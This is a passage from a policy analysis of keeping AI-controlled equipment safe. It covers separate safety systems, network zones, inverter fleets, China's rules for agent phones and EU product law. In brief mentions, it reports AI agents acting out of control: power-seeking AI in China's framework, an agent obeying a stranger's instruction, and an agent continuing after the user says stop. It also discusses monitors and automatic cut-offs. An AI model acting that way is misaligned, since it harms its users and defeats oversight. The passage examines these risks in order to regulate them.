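The same reasoning applies when the AI causes the emergency and the safety system has to end it. Suppose the AI lets the reactor overheat once a year. An independent channel that fails with a probability of 0.0044 allows an accident about once in 230 years. Now suppose the AI and the safety system use the same thermometer, and one in ten overheatings happens because it reads too low. In those cases, the low reading causes the AI to keep heating and prevents the safety system from triggering. These cases alone cause an accident about once every ten years, however reliable the safety computer and valve are.

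Shared software has the same effect. If both systems use the same program to convert the sensor's signal into a temperature, a programming error affects both, and a faulty update can reach both at once. If they share a network, an intruder who hijacks the AI may also be able to change the 200 °C limit. The safety system therefore needs its own sensors, software and network. The AI may still read the safety system's measurements, as long as it cannot change them or send the safety system commands.

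### Failure rates for learned models

The calculation assumes that parts fail at random, as valves and sensors do. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the calculation does not carry over to software, whose failures are systematic. They come from the design and recur in the same conditions until someone changes the design. Methods that treat software as if it wore out therefore don't reveal these design errors. Khlaaf considers such methods even less suitable for learned models because of their scale and complexity. Two copies of a model share its design faults, so *β* is 100% when they receive the same picture.

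A maker could instead measure how often the model fails in tests. By the formula used for trial updates, handling 3,000 emergencies without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000, the boundary of level 3. Simulating 3,000 emergencies is feasible, but making them resemble the plant's real emergencies is much harder, since serious ones are rare and may involve combinations of events nobody has thought of. The result would apply only to the tested version of the model and the tested range of conditions. Khlaaf recommends defining this range explicitly, as makers of self-driving cars do when they specify the roads and weather they designed a car for.

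Many plants would also gain little from putting AI into the safety system. The 61508 Association works through an example in which three sensors, redundant computers and two valves protect a plant from excessive pressure. The protection fails with a probability of about 0.0013. The valves account for about 80% of that probability, while the computers contribute only 0.000002. Supporting the claim that a learned model fails as rarely as those computers would take about 1.6 million tests without a failure, and using the model would not make the valves stick less often. The case for AI is stronger where a simple sensor cannot detect the danger, for instance when a robot has to tell a person from a stack of boxes.

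Standards for such uses are still incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report without binding requirements, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, available from the British standards body BSI, applies directly to one class of AI software, but applies to a second class only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The TS 22440 volume of examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. Until these documents are finished, using a conventional safety system to guard AI-controlled equipment is much easier to justify than relying on AI to keep the plant safe.

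### Network zones

Separate sensors and software do not help if an intruder can move from the AI's computer to the safety computer. The third edition of IEC 61508 contains few requirements of its own against deliberate attacks, and IEC, which publishes it, refers engineers to another series, IEC 62443. Under IEC 62443, a plant's operator divides the equipment into zones, which are groups with similar security needs. The operator controls all traffic between zones, which passes only through connections called conduits.

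The chemical plant could make its offices, control system and safety system separate zones. The conduit from the control system to the offices would let temperature readings out and nothing in. The conduit from the safety system to the control room would carry status reports out but no commands in. If an office employee opened an infected e-mail, the intruder would then have no direct route to the steam valve. Zones do not help against an infected laptop that a technician carries into the control room, so the operator also has to control such devices.

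CISA and its partners recommend a similar arrangement for AI. The plant should send data out to the AI, preferably over a one-way connection, and the AI should have no permanent access to the plant's network. This suits a maintenance AI, which only reads data, but a tuning AI also has to send data back. The operator could restrict the return conduit to a single number, the proposed temperature, and have a simple program reject anything above 185 °C. An intruder who controlled the AI could then waste steam but not overheat the reactor.

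### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. A person can practically approve a new reactor temperature that an AI proposes for the coming shift, but not every movement of a robot arm.

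Under the guidance, operators should also keep a way to run the plant without AI, either with conventional automation or by hand, and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch to this backup. The backup works only if somebody still knows how to run the plant, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

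Buyers often do not know what AI a machine contains. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA therefore advises operators to have the supplier state in the contract which AI features a product has, and to ask where the models run. The operator should be able to switch these features off, and should ask whether the product can work without constant access to the supplier's servers. The answer would also show whether a failure at the supplier could halt the plant.

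The guidance includes an example of a fictional plant that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the guidance lists from wrong predictions is that staff replace equipment too early. It is more dangerous if the AI reports a failing generator as healthy and staff postpone the repair. Operators who copy the example should add a limit on how many failures the AI can miss.

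All of this is voluntary. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mainly address office computing and that AI may not meet critical infrastructure safety standards.

### Solar inverters as a fleet

Devices that are individually harmless can disrupt a power grid if many of them fail. Solar inverters, for example, convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. Most are connected to the internet, and their makers can often access them remotely for maintenance and updates. Inverters don't need AI to work, but they illustrate the risk of a maker having remote access to a large number of devices.

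A typical household inverter has a capacity of about 10 kilowatts, and nobody beyond the household notices if it fails. The continental European grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, about as much as two very large nuclear reactors produce. It takes

3,000,000 kW ÷ 10 kW = 300,000

inverters at full output to lose that much at once. On a hazy day when they produce half their capacity, it takes 600,000, and at night the attack has no effect. According to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), a handful of Chinese manufacturers supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, so 3 gigawatts is less than 1.4% of their fleet.

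Exceeding the reserve would not necessarily black out the continent, because grid operators can still disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. Christoph Podewils, secretary general of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told DW that control of roughly 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruptions. His organisation represents European manufacturers, who would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors, but even his higher figure is under 5% of the Chinese-made fleet.

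In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American energy officials were reassessing the risk from these inverters. Two people familiar with the matter said experts had found unexplained communication equipment inside some of them. One source said undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Electricity companies typically install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, but a hidden radio could bypass them.

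Reuters named neither source for its report and could not determine how many devices the officials had examined. pv magazine could not verify the story (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). An undocumented radio could be a deliberate back door, or a part that the manufacturer uses in another version of the product and never removed. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the number of devices, their models and what the radios transmitted. DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

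No one disputes that inverter makers have remote access to their devices, and this access is dangerous even without a hidden radio. Podewils says all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", which they normally use for safety or to stabilise the grid. An intruder who gets into a maker's server, as a hobbyist got into DJI's, could use the same switch.

In May 2026, the European Commission confirmed that certain EU funds could no longer pay for Chinese-made inverters. The measure does not cover purchases by member states, and existing inverters can stay in operation. It reduces the danger that a government orders a manufacturer to switch off its inverters, but only in new EU-funded projects, and it does not protect against someone breaking into a European manufacturer's server.

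A limit inside each inverter would work against both. If every inverter waited for a random time of up to an hour before carrying out a remote command to switch off, the 3 gigawatts would disappear at about 50 megawatts a minute. That would give grid operators time to start other power stations. An inverter would still disconnect immediately if it detected a fault itself. Like a household robot's speed limit, the delay should be on a separate chip that updates cannot change.

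### China's plans for industrial agents

China's government wants AI closer to the production process than CISA recommends. Its January 2026 opinions on "AI + manufacturing" call for AI in core process control, process optimisation and scheduling, and for companies to upgrade their control systems with AI. By 2027, the government wants three to five general-purpose models applied deeply in manufacturing, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications.

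This plan includes industrial agents, which carry out production tasks. The government intends to develop them, promote their use in the cloud, create open protocols that let them work together, and publish guidance for companies. It also plans to classify and grade agents, and to explore ways of registering them, verifying their identity and controlling their access. Verified identity would let a plant reject an unknown agent and trace a harmful command to its source, but it would not stop a registered agent from sending a wrong command.

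When agents run in the cloud, one bad update or network failure can affect hundreds of factories at once. The opinions partly allow for this by recommending that smaller models run close to the machines when production needs a quick response. They also advise companies to use AI first in management and product design and extend it to production step by step, which gives companies time to learn from mistakes that don't injure anyone.

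Feng and colleagues point out that the Chinese word for safety also means security. Most of the protective measures in the opinions concern security or the quality of the models' answers. Under the opinions, companies should protect their data and networks, filter the AI's inputs and outputs, and regularly test industrial models for accuracy and invented answers. The government also plans standards for emergency response and a system for sharing risk information. The opinions do not mention integrity levels or a separate shutdown system, so a plant has to take these from existing functional safety standards.

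The industry ministry sounded more cautious later in the year. On 20 October 2026, etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, reported that the ministry was drafting a new policy on intelligent manufacturing. The ministry named scheduling, parameter tuning, defect detection and equipment maintenance as uses for industrial agents, and said it would promote each agent only once it was mature. For a tuning agent, one measure of maturity should be how often the plant's safety system has to intervene. If interventions become more frequent after the agent takes over, the agent is reducing the plant's safety margin, even if production has improved and no accident has happened.

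## China's rules for devices that carry AI agents

On 6 November 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice that extends the tests for network-entry licences to preinstalled AI agents. Telecommunications terminals in China already needed this licence before they could connect to public networks. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) defines an agent terminal as a phone, tablet, wearable or other telecommunications terminal that comes with an agent installed. A ministry official told Xinhua that the rules should protect users, increase trust in agents and encourage people to buy the new devices.

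### One phone from test to upgrade

The makers of such phones already deal with a second authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which keeps a register of generative AI services. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】努比亞完成AI智能體大模型備案，首款AI手機將搭載豆包手機助手* (2026), the CAC published seven filings for AI that runs on phones on 15 July 2026, among them Apple Intelligence and the Doubao model on ZTE's Nubia phone. Suppose Nubia now builds a successor. Under the notice's four paragraphs of tasks, which IT之家 reproduced, the phone would go through these steps:

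1. **Matching test.** The agent's developer checks that the agent works properly on this model of phone. The check covers permissions, communication, network and data security, users' rights, and how the agent carries out tasks. The developer lists the compatible phones and operating systems on the agent's settings page.
2. **Network-entry test.** The matching test becomes part of the licence test. The phone also undergoes an assessment of fraud risk and a test of its ability to prevent fraud, and the agent should have a unique identity code.
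3. **Licence and sale.** The phones sold must be the same as the phone that passed. If the maker changes the phone in a major way, it has to inform the ministry and have the phone tested again.
4. **Access to apps.** App stores ask each app's developer to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate the app. Without this consent, the agent must leave the app alone.
5. **Upgrade.** Before upgrading the agent on phones already in use, the maker submits a plan to the ministry. After the upgrade it submits a report, and the ministry consults experts and collects opinions. Only then may the maker formally offer the new service.

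The matching test examines an agent and a device together, because an agent that works on one phone may press the wrong button on another. Economic Daily's *划界立规引导AI健康发展* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, criticizes agents that run smoothly in demonstrations but stall or crash on other devices. CAICT and several test laboratories will build a register of which agent versions match which phones, according to Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026). The four paragraphs set no pass mark and leave this to "relevant standards". The 80% success rate that earns a phone an L3 grade under GB/Z 177-2026 would be too low a pass mark for an agent that handles payments.

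The paragraphs on licensing and upgrades both mention fraud. OhmyNews' *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다* (2026), a Korean commentary, concludes that Chinese agent security is more about preventing fraud than about AI ethics. It points out that remote-control fraud requires the same power over the screen that an agent has. Focusing on fraud makes sense for phones, where the worst likely harm is an irreversible payment, but it would miss most of what can go wrong with a robot.

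The app consent rule settles the question behind the Doubao phone dispute in the app companies' favour. But like ByteDance's protocol, it works only if the agent's software obeys an app's refusal. The paragraphs require stores to check that agents have passed their matching tests and to remove those that have not. They don't require a similar check that agents obey refusals.

### When the experts see an upgrade

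Chinese newspapers report that upgrades must pass review before any phone receives the new software. Shanghai Securities News' *智能体终端准入新规落地* (2026) reports that some makers used to release new functions first and file the paperwork later, and that the notice ends this practice. Economic Daily also reports that the expert review comes before delivery to users.

The text that IT之家 reproduced has a different order. The maker submits its plan, carries out the upgrade on the live network, and submits a report afterwards. Experts then review whether the maker may "formally" provide the service. This most naturally reads as a trial in which some users receive the new agent, the ministry looks at the results, and everyone else gets it later. The requirement that the maker state the time, scale and user groups in its plan supports this reading.

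A trial is a better basis for a review than a plan, because the experts can see what the agent did on real phones. But a small trial misses rare faults, and the paragraphs don't set a minimum size or specify what the report must contain. To be useful, the report would have to give the number of tasks the agent attempted and the number that went wrong, for both the new and old versions.

Two points remain unclear. The first is the difference between an upgrade and a "major change", which requires the phone to be tested again in a laboratory. A new model that interprets instructions differently could be either, and the maker has an obvious interest in calling it an upgrade. The second is whether the rule applies when the maker replaces the model in its data centre. The rule covers upgrades delivered over the air "and by other means", and the ministry should state that this includes such replacements.

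### Identity codes and the chain of trust

The identity code comes from a series of seven national standards on agent interconnection that China published in June 2026. The standards cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find one another, interact and use tools. Yesky's *各自为战vs统一协同* explains that companies had developed incompatible interfaces, so connecting each new agent took separate work, and that agents had no common way to verify whom they were dealing with.

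The code has two levels, one for the agent and one for each instance of it. For a phone assistant, this would mean one code for the product and another for the copy on a particular phone. A bank can then refuse only the copy on a hijacked phone, or refuse every copy if the model is faulty. The notice requires a "unique identity code" but does not specify which level.

A code alone proves nothing, because any program can send a number. The standards therefore include public-key certificates, hardware security modules and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. With these parts, a bank's app could check an agent as follows:

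1. When the developer registers the agent, a registration body verifies the developer's identity and assigns the code.
2. The body issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the code to a public key. The matching private key stays in the phone's protected hardware.
3. When the agent contacts the bank, the phone's hardware signs a random number from the bank with the private key, as in remote attestation.
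4. The bank checks this signature against the certificate, the certificate against the registration body's own key, and whether the body has since withdrawn the certificate.

This check shows who registered the agent, while attestation shows which software the phone started with. The bank no longer has to guess from the timing of swipes whether a person or an agent is using its app.

A genuine agent that follows a stranger's instruction, as in Tel Aviv, would pass every step above, and only a log could show where the instruction came from. Shanghai Securities News is therefore too optimistic in expecting the codes to make everything an agent does traceable and to clarify who is responsible. China's market regulator is still preparing standards for auditing agents, according to etnet.

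The identity codes are also not yet mandatory. The seven standards are guidance, and under the notice agents "should refer to" them. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reproduces this wording. The market regulator intends to make the identity-code parts mandatory "in due course" but has not given a date.

### From a distant scenario to an operational risk

China's policy on loss of control first addressed AI far more capable than a phone assistant. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, traces the policy to the AI safety framework published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

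The expanded framework of September 2025 described how loss of control might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert interpretation on the CAC's website linked to risks that threaten human survival. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

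In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents that brought the idea of loss of control closer to ordinary products. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named phone assistants first among the new agent products and listed the products' risks as leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss-of-control". The official attributed these risks to the agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines place "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. An agent can get out of control in this sense without a leap in intelligence or any tendency to seek power, and phone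 owners are much more likely to encounter this kind of failure than one that involves either.

It is less certain how much the guidelines demand. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to become better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In the bilingual text published by the China newsletter Sinocism, these four abilities appear in a paragraph on software tools, alongside research on agent frameworks and components. The paragraph calls for developing tools such as anomaly detection to improve these abilities. It reads as a research goal and does not oblige the maker of a particular phone to include a way to block the phone's agent.

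The guidelines also give users the final say over what an agent decides autonomously. This principle will have no effect without a list of actions, such as payments, that require a confirmation the agent cannot supply.

The same document is meant to spread agents quickly. 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規* (2026) counts 19 typical uses in it, from manufacturing to government services, and reports a target of more than 70% adoption for new intelligent terminals and agents by 2027. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argues in the article that clear rules help adoption by reducing uncertainty for companies and giving the public a reason to trust the products. He may be right, but a ministry with an adoption target will find it harder to hold back a popular phone.

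### The reported mandatory standard

A mandatory national standard on agent security could turn these principles into tests. Delo.ua's *Китай готується до сценаріїв виходу штучного інтелекту з-під контролю людини*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, states that China is drafting one and calls it the first in the world. The summary gives no number, drafting body or date for it, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times does not mention it, so the standard is best treated as a reported plan.

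Other documents make such a plan plausible. The May guidelines support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, the media and public security. CAICT (2026) reports that an industry working group discussed in April a draft standard on AI security governance for terminals. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News in November that independent security audits should become a compulsory national standard for agents entering the network, which suggests that they were not yet compulsory.

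### What the rules leave out

Two days before the notice, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Xiaomi published a voluntary pact on agents, with 20 organisations behind it. Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) summarises its eight commitments. Set beside the four paragraphs of the notice, they show where the duties stop:

| Function | Notice of 6 November | Voluntary pact of 4 November |
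|---|---|---|
| Admission | Matching test, fraud assessment, licence | Risk assessment |
| Identity | Unique code that should refer to the national standards | A system of trust for agents |
| Changes after sale | Plan, report and expert review | Not among the reported commitments |
| Monitoring during use | None | Monitoring of agents in operation |
| Stopping | None | Automatic cut-off when behaviour is abnormal |
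| Incident reports | None | Not among the reported commitments |

The notice has strong requirements for the period before a phone or a new version of its agent is released, but almost none for how the agent behaves in everyday use. A maker could comply with all four paragraphs and still sell a phone whose agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. The standards behind the matching test may prevent this, since the test covers task execution and users' rights, but the notice does not make a stop function a condition of the licence.

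The report on an upgrade also does not replace incident reports. It covers only the period of the upgrade, and many faults appear later, when an app changes its layout or a fraudster finds a new trick. China's general cybersecurity rules may require a maker to report a break-in, but it is not a break-in when an agent misunderstands its owner and empties an account.

The companies evidently consider monitoring and an automatic cut-off feasible, because they have promised both. According to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*, CAICT says the pact carries out the May guidelines' call for self-discipline, and the signatories will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. Neither industry bodies nor the public can see what happens inside a company's servers. The simplest improvement would be to move the cut-off from the pact into the licence test. The laboratory would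 give the agent a long task, interrupt it at random moments, and count how many further actions it takes.

### The case for review and the objections to it

The argument for reviewing agents in advance is based on the number of devices that run them. A faulty agent on ten million phones can make ten million wrong payments before the first complaint reaches an official, and courts can do little to recover money that has left the country. Users can't protect themselves by choosing carefully either, because they often can't tell what an upgrade will do. Economic Daily compares many upgrades to a blind box, a sealed package with unknown contents, and quotes car owners who say they never know whether the next one will fix a problem or make it worse.

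Review becomes dangerous when the upgrade is a security fix, because the four paragraphs contain no exception for such fixes and no deadline for the experts. If criminals exploit a flaw in an agent and the number of hijacked phones doubles every three days, 100 hijacked phones become about 100,000 during a thirty-day review. The actual delay depends on how the ministry interprets the text. If a maker can send the fix to all users as part of the "upgrade" and wait only for permission to offer it formally, there may be no delay, but a bad upgrade can then reach all users in the same way. A better rule would let makers immediately send out any change that only closes a flaw or removes a permission, with a review afterwards, and keep the waiting period for changes that let the agent do more.

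The cost will be hardest on small makers. Economic Daily concedes that companies may have to spend more on matching, testing and risk assessment in the short term, but expects the rules to curb ruinous competition. If each upgrade cost 500,000 yuan in tests and paperwork (an invented figure) and a maker upgraded its agent every month, the annual cost would be 0.6 yuan per phone with 10 million phones in use, but 300 yuan per phone with 20,000. The small maker would probably upgrade less often, leaving its customers with known faults for longer. Independent developers must also test their agents on every brand of phone, while a phone maker tests only on its own. Shared test results, which CAICT's register could provide, would help both small makers and independent developers.

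The state also gains power over the devices. The upgrade plan has to describe the maker's business model as well as its security measures, so the ministry can object to an agent for reasons unrelated to safety. It can also delay an agent, and the four paragraphs don't require it to give a reason. Identity codes could also make users easier to track. If every app sees the code of the copy on a user's phone, anyone who can combine the apps' records can link that user's activity across them, such as in a pharmacy app and a banking app. Some of this could be avoided if the ministry published its reasons for each refusal and agents showed each app a different code that only the registration body could trace back. The notice does not give the state a way to disable phones remotely, which would be a far greater power.

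The largest gap concerns devices that need no network-entry licence. Economic Daily writes that connected cars and humanoid robots are agent terminals in a broader sense, but the notice covers only telecommunications terminals. It might cover a robot with its own mobile connection but probably not one that connects through a home router, although both could injure someone in the same way. China's standards on agent interconnection mention robots as a typical use, so a robot may one day have an identity code. The mandatory standard for self-driving cars shows that China can require a device to reach a safe state by itself, but neither that standard nor the notice requires anyone to test whether a household robot with an agent stops.

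## Product and security law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

China reviews a phone's agent before sale and again before upgrades. In the European Union, the maker of a household robot mostly has to establish for itself that the design is safe, sometimes with an outside assessor, and must pay compensation if a defect injures someone. Much of the European law has been passed but does not yet apply. American authorities rely more on recalls after something has gone wrong. Britain sets a short list of minimum security rules.

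### One robot and four European laws

Suppose a company starts selling the robot that carries soup in Germany in February 2027. CMS's *Physical AI: embodied AI gives rise to new legal requirements* (2026), an overview by a law firm, lists the laws such a robot meets. Four matter most for keeping it under control:

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reports, 11 December 2027 for the rest | Report exploited flaws, design securely, provide security updates |
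| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safe controls, stopping, logs |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Human oversight, robustness, logs |

In February 2027, the company must therefore report exploited flaws and can be liable for the robot's software, but the Cyber Resilience Act's design rules do not yet apply. Radio equipment law partly fills this gap because it has included cybersecurity requirements since August 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that AiMOGA, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, obtained European certificates for its Mornine humanoid under both the machinery and radio rules. AiMOGA says Mornine is the first humanoid certified under both. The certificates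 cover mechanical, electrical and functional safety, wireless communication and data protection, but do not show that the robot will interpret every instruction correctly.

### Whether a household robot is a machine

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, excludes household appliances for domestic use if the low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover them. A vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is such an appliance, but the law firm SKW Schwarz says humanoids are generally machinery. The soup robot could be classified either way because it does housework but has an arm that can injure someone.

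An excluded robot must still be safe under the radio equipment rules, but it does not have to meet the Machinery Regulation's detailed requirements on stopping and lost connections. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) stresses that the regulation addresses contact between people and robots, which matters as robots move from factories into everyday settings. The exclusion weakens this protection in homes, where the people near a robot have no safety training.

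### Safe controls and machines that learn

If the soup robot is machinery, it must not let anything it holds fall, even if the power or network fails. Its controls must withstand foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard, and neither the robot nor its operator may change safety settings in a dangerous way, including while the robot learns. These rules support a safety envelope, though they do not require one on a separate chip.

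A robot with "self-evolving" behaviour must meet further requirements. It must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record its safety software's decisions, and the maker must make sure this data remains available for a year. Records of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years. Both kinds of record are only for demonstrating compliance when an authority asks, so an injured guest cannot use these provisions to obtain them.

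An outside body must assess any self-evolving system that performs a safety function. It is unclear whether this rule covers a model that detects children and triggers the brakes but stopped learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that most learned models count, because their behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) also applies the rule to any machine that uses machine learning for safety. Intertek earns money from assessments, and "self-evolving" better describes a model that keeps changing than one that has stopped. But the broader reading would protect people better, since a model that has stopped learning can also fail to detect a child.

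The rule on substantial modifications does not always cover the maker's own updates. A modification is substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires additional protection. A planned monthly model update is therefore not substantial, even if it changes the robot's behaviour more than a repair would. The maker has to consider foreseeable changes in its risk assessment before sale, but it may not know then how later models will behave.

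### Whether a manual stop is required

The Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop. It also requires an emergency stop, unless the machine is hand-held or an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. These rules do not apply to a machine's travel, so the arm that carries the soup needs a stop control, but separate rules cover the wheels.

The law requires a remote-controlled machine to have a watchdog, which stops it automatically if the operator loses control or an expected signal fails to arrive. An autonomous machine must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles, or do both. These rules do not clearly require a button that lets a bystander stop a moving robot. A sensible manufacturer would still connect one button to both the arm and the wheels.

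An autonomous mobile machine must also have, "where relevant", a function that lets a remote supervisor see what it is doing, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while this function is inactive. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a household robot from working through a night without a network, but it would also stop the robot whenever the router restarts. Makers will probably argue that remote supervision is not relevant in a private home.

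Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar means of interruption that brings them to a safe state. Perez points out that the Act leaves the use of this control to private actors and does not empower a public authority to use it. The Act also does not oblige anyone to supervise a robot in a private home, because its duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity.

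### High-risk AI after the omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to a European Parliament research note updated in October.

The omnibus also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, robustness, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A robot sold in February 2027 will not have to meet them yet.

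*AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the change because it avoids double assessment. The statement estimates that double assessment would cost a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs tasks once left to mechanical safeguards or human judgement, so its failure can be fatal. Both points have merit. A single assessment can protect people just as well, but the omnibus delayed the specific AI requirements from August 2027 to August 2028.

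If the soup robot is a household appliance, it stays under the AI Act through the radio equipment rules. Its AI is then high-risk only if the product must undergo an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. Many makers of radio equipment can avoid such an assessment by following recognised standards, and it is unclear how this affects the classification. CMS expected the Commission's final guidelines on classification by the end of 2026.

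The new definition of a safety component is open to interpretation. It covers a component that is meant to reduce risk or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the omnibus's introduction, AI meant solely for convenience, automation or user assistance does not fulfil a safety function. A maker could describe the soup robot's AI as a convenience, but it should still count under the second part of the definition because its failure could scald someone. An agent that pays bills on a phone would probably not be high-risk under either part.

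A maker can also delay the AI Act's duties by launching early. If it lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk device before the deadline, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A household robot launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting them. It could lose this exemption if replacing its AI model overnight counts as a significant design change.

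### Which failures companies must report

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. From December 2027, it must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period based on how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Five years of updates would not normally be enough for a robot that owners expect to use for ten.

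"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence of malicious use. The flaw in DJI's vacuum cleaners exposed thousands of homes, but DJI attributed nearly all the activity it found to researchers. If the same thing happened today, DJI's duty to report it would depend largely on whether the company considered its "handful of potential exceptions" malicious. A better rule would also require a report when strangers could have controlled more than a certain number of devices.

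If a robot spills soup because it misread an instruction, its maker has no security flaw to report. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires makers of consumer products to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. No general rule requires a report when a robot narrowly misses a child, although such reports would help other makers find the same fault.

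### When another company changes the model

Many robots will depend on an AI model that another company runs on its own servers. If that company replaces the model and the new version makes the robot pour soup over a guest, the guest can claim compensation from the robot's maker without proving negligence. The guest still has to show a defect, damage and a connection between them. However, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the court will presume the defect in some circumstances.

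The model's supplier may also be liable, because the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) makes this point about surgical robots and adds that compliance with the AI Act does not prevent such a claim. The robot's maker also remains responsible under the directive for later changes within its control, including supplier updates that the maker authorised. A contract that lets the supplier change the model at any time would probably count as authorisation. Osborne Clarke thinks responsibility could extend to people who label training data, but this is less certain because they may not supply a component.

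The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. It therefore does not cover a phone owner's loss when their agent pays the wrong person. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025, so such cases will have to be settled under banking, contract and national liability law.

Preventing the accident requires the supplier to share information before the model changes. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes a related duty on the original provider of a high-risk system to disclose known failure modes and give access for testing when another company becomes the provider. The omnibus added fines for breaking the AI Act's supply-chain duties, but these duties are in Article 25, which is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Makers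 of robots that count as machinery may therefore have to secure this access by contract, along with the right to keep the old model until they have tested the new one.

### United Nations rules for vehicles

Two United Nations regulations set cybersecurity and software update requirements for cars in the European Union and many other countries. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and monitor attacks. Under Regulation 156, it must track software versions, protect updates from tampering, and check whether each update affects a property that the authorities have approved. If an update does, the manufacturer needs approval for the change. After a failed update, the car must return to its previous software version or go to a safe state. The EU applied both regulations to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July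 2024.

Regulation 156 controls changes more strictly than the Machinery Regulation does, but it still depends on the manufacturer recognising what an update will affect. In August 2025, Waymo did not foresee that an update would make its cars pass stopped school buses. A manufacturer that made the same mistake under Regulation 156 would not ask for approval of that change.

The planned global regulation on automated driving focuses on how the whole system behaves. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, and monitor its cars in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the responsible world forum for a vote in June. If the vote passes, countries have six months to object, so the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. The UN plans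 a parallel version for countries that, like the United States, do not approve vehicles in advance, and each of them would have to write it into national law.

### Britain's minimum security rules

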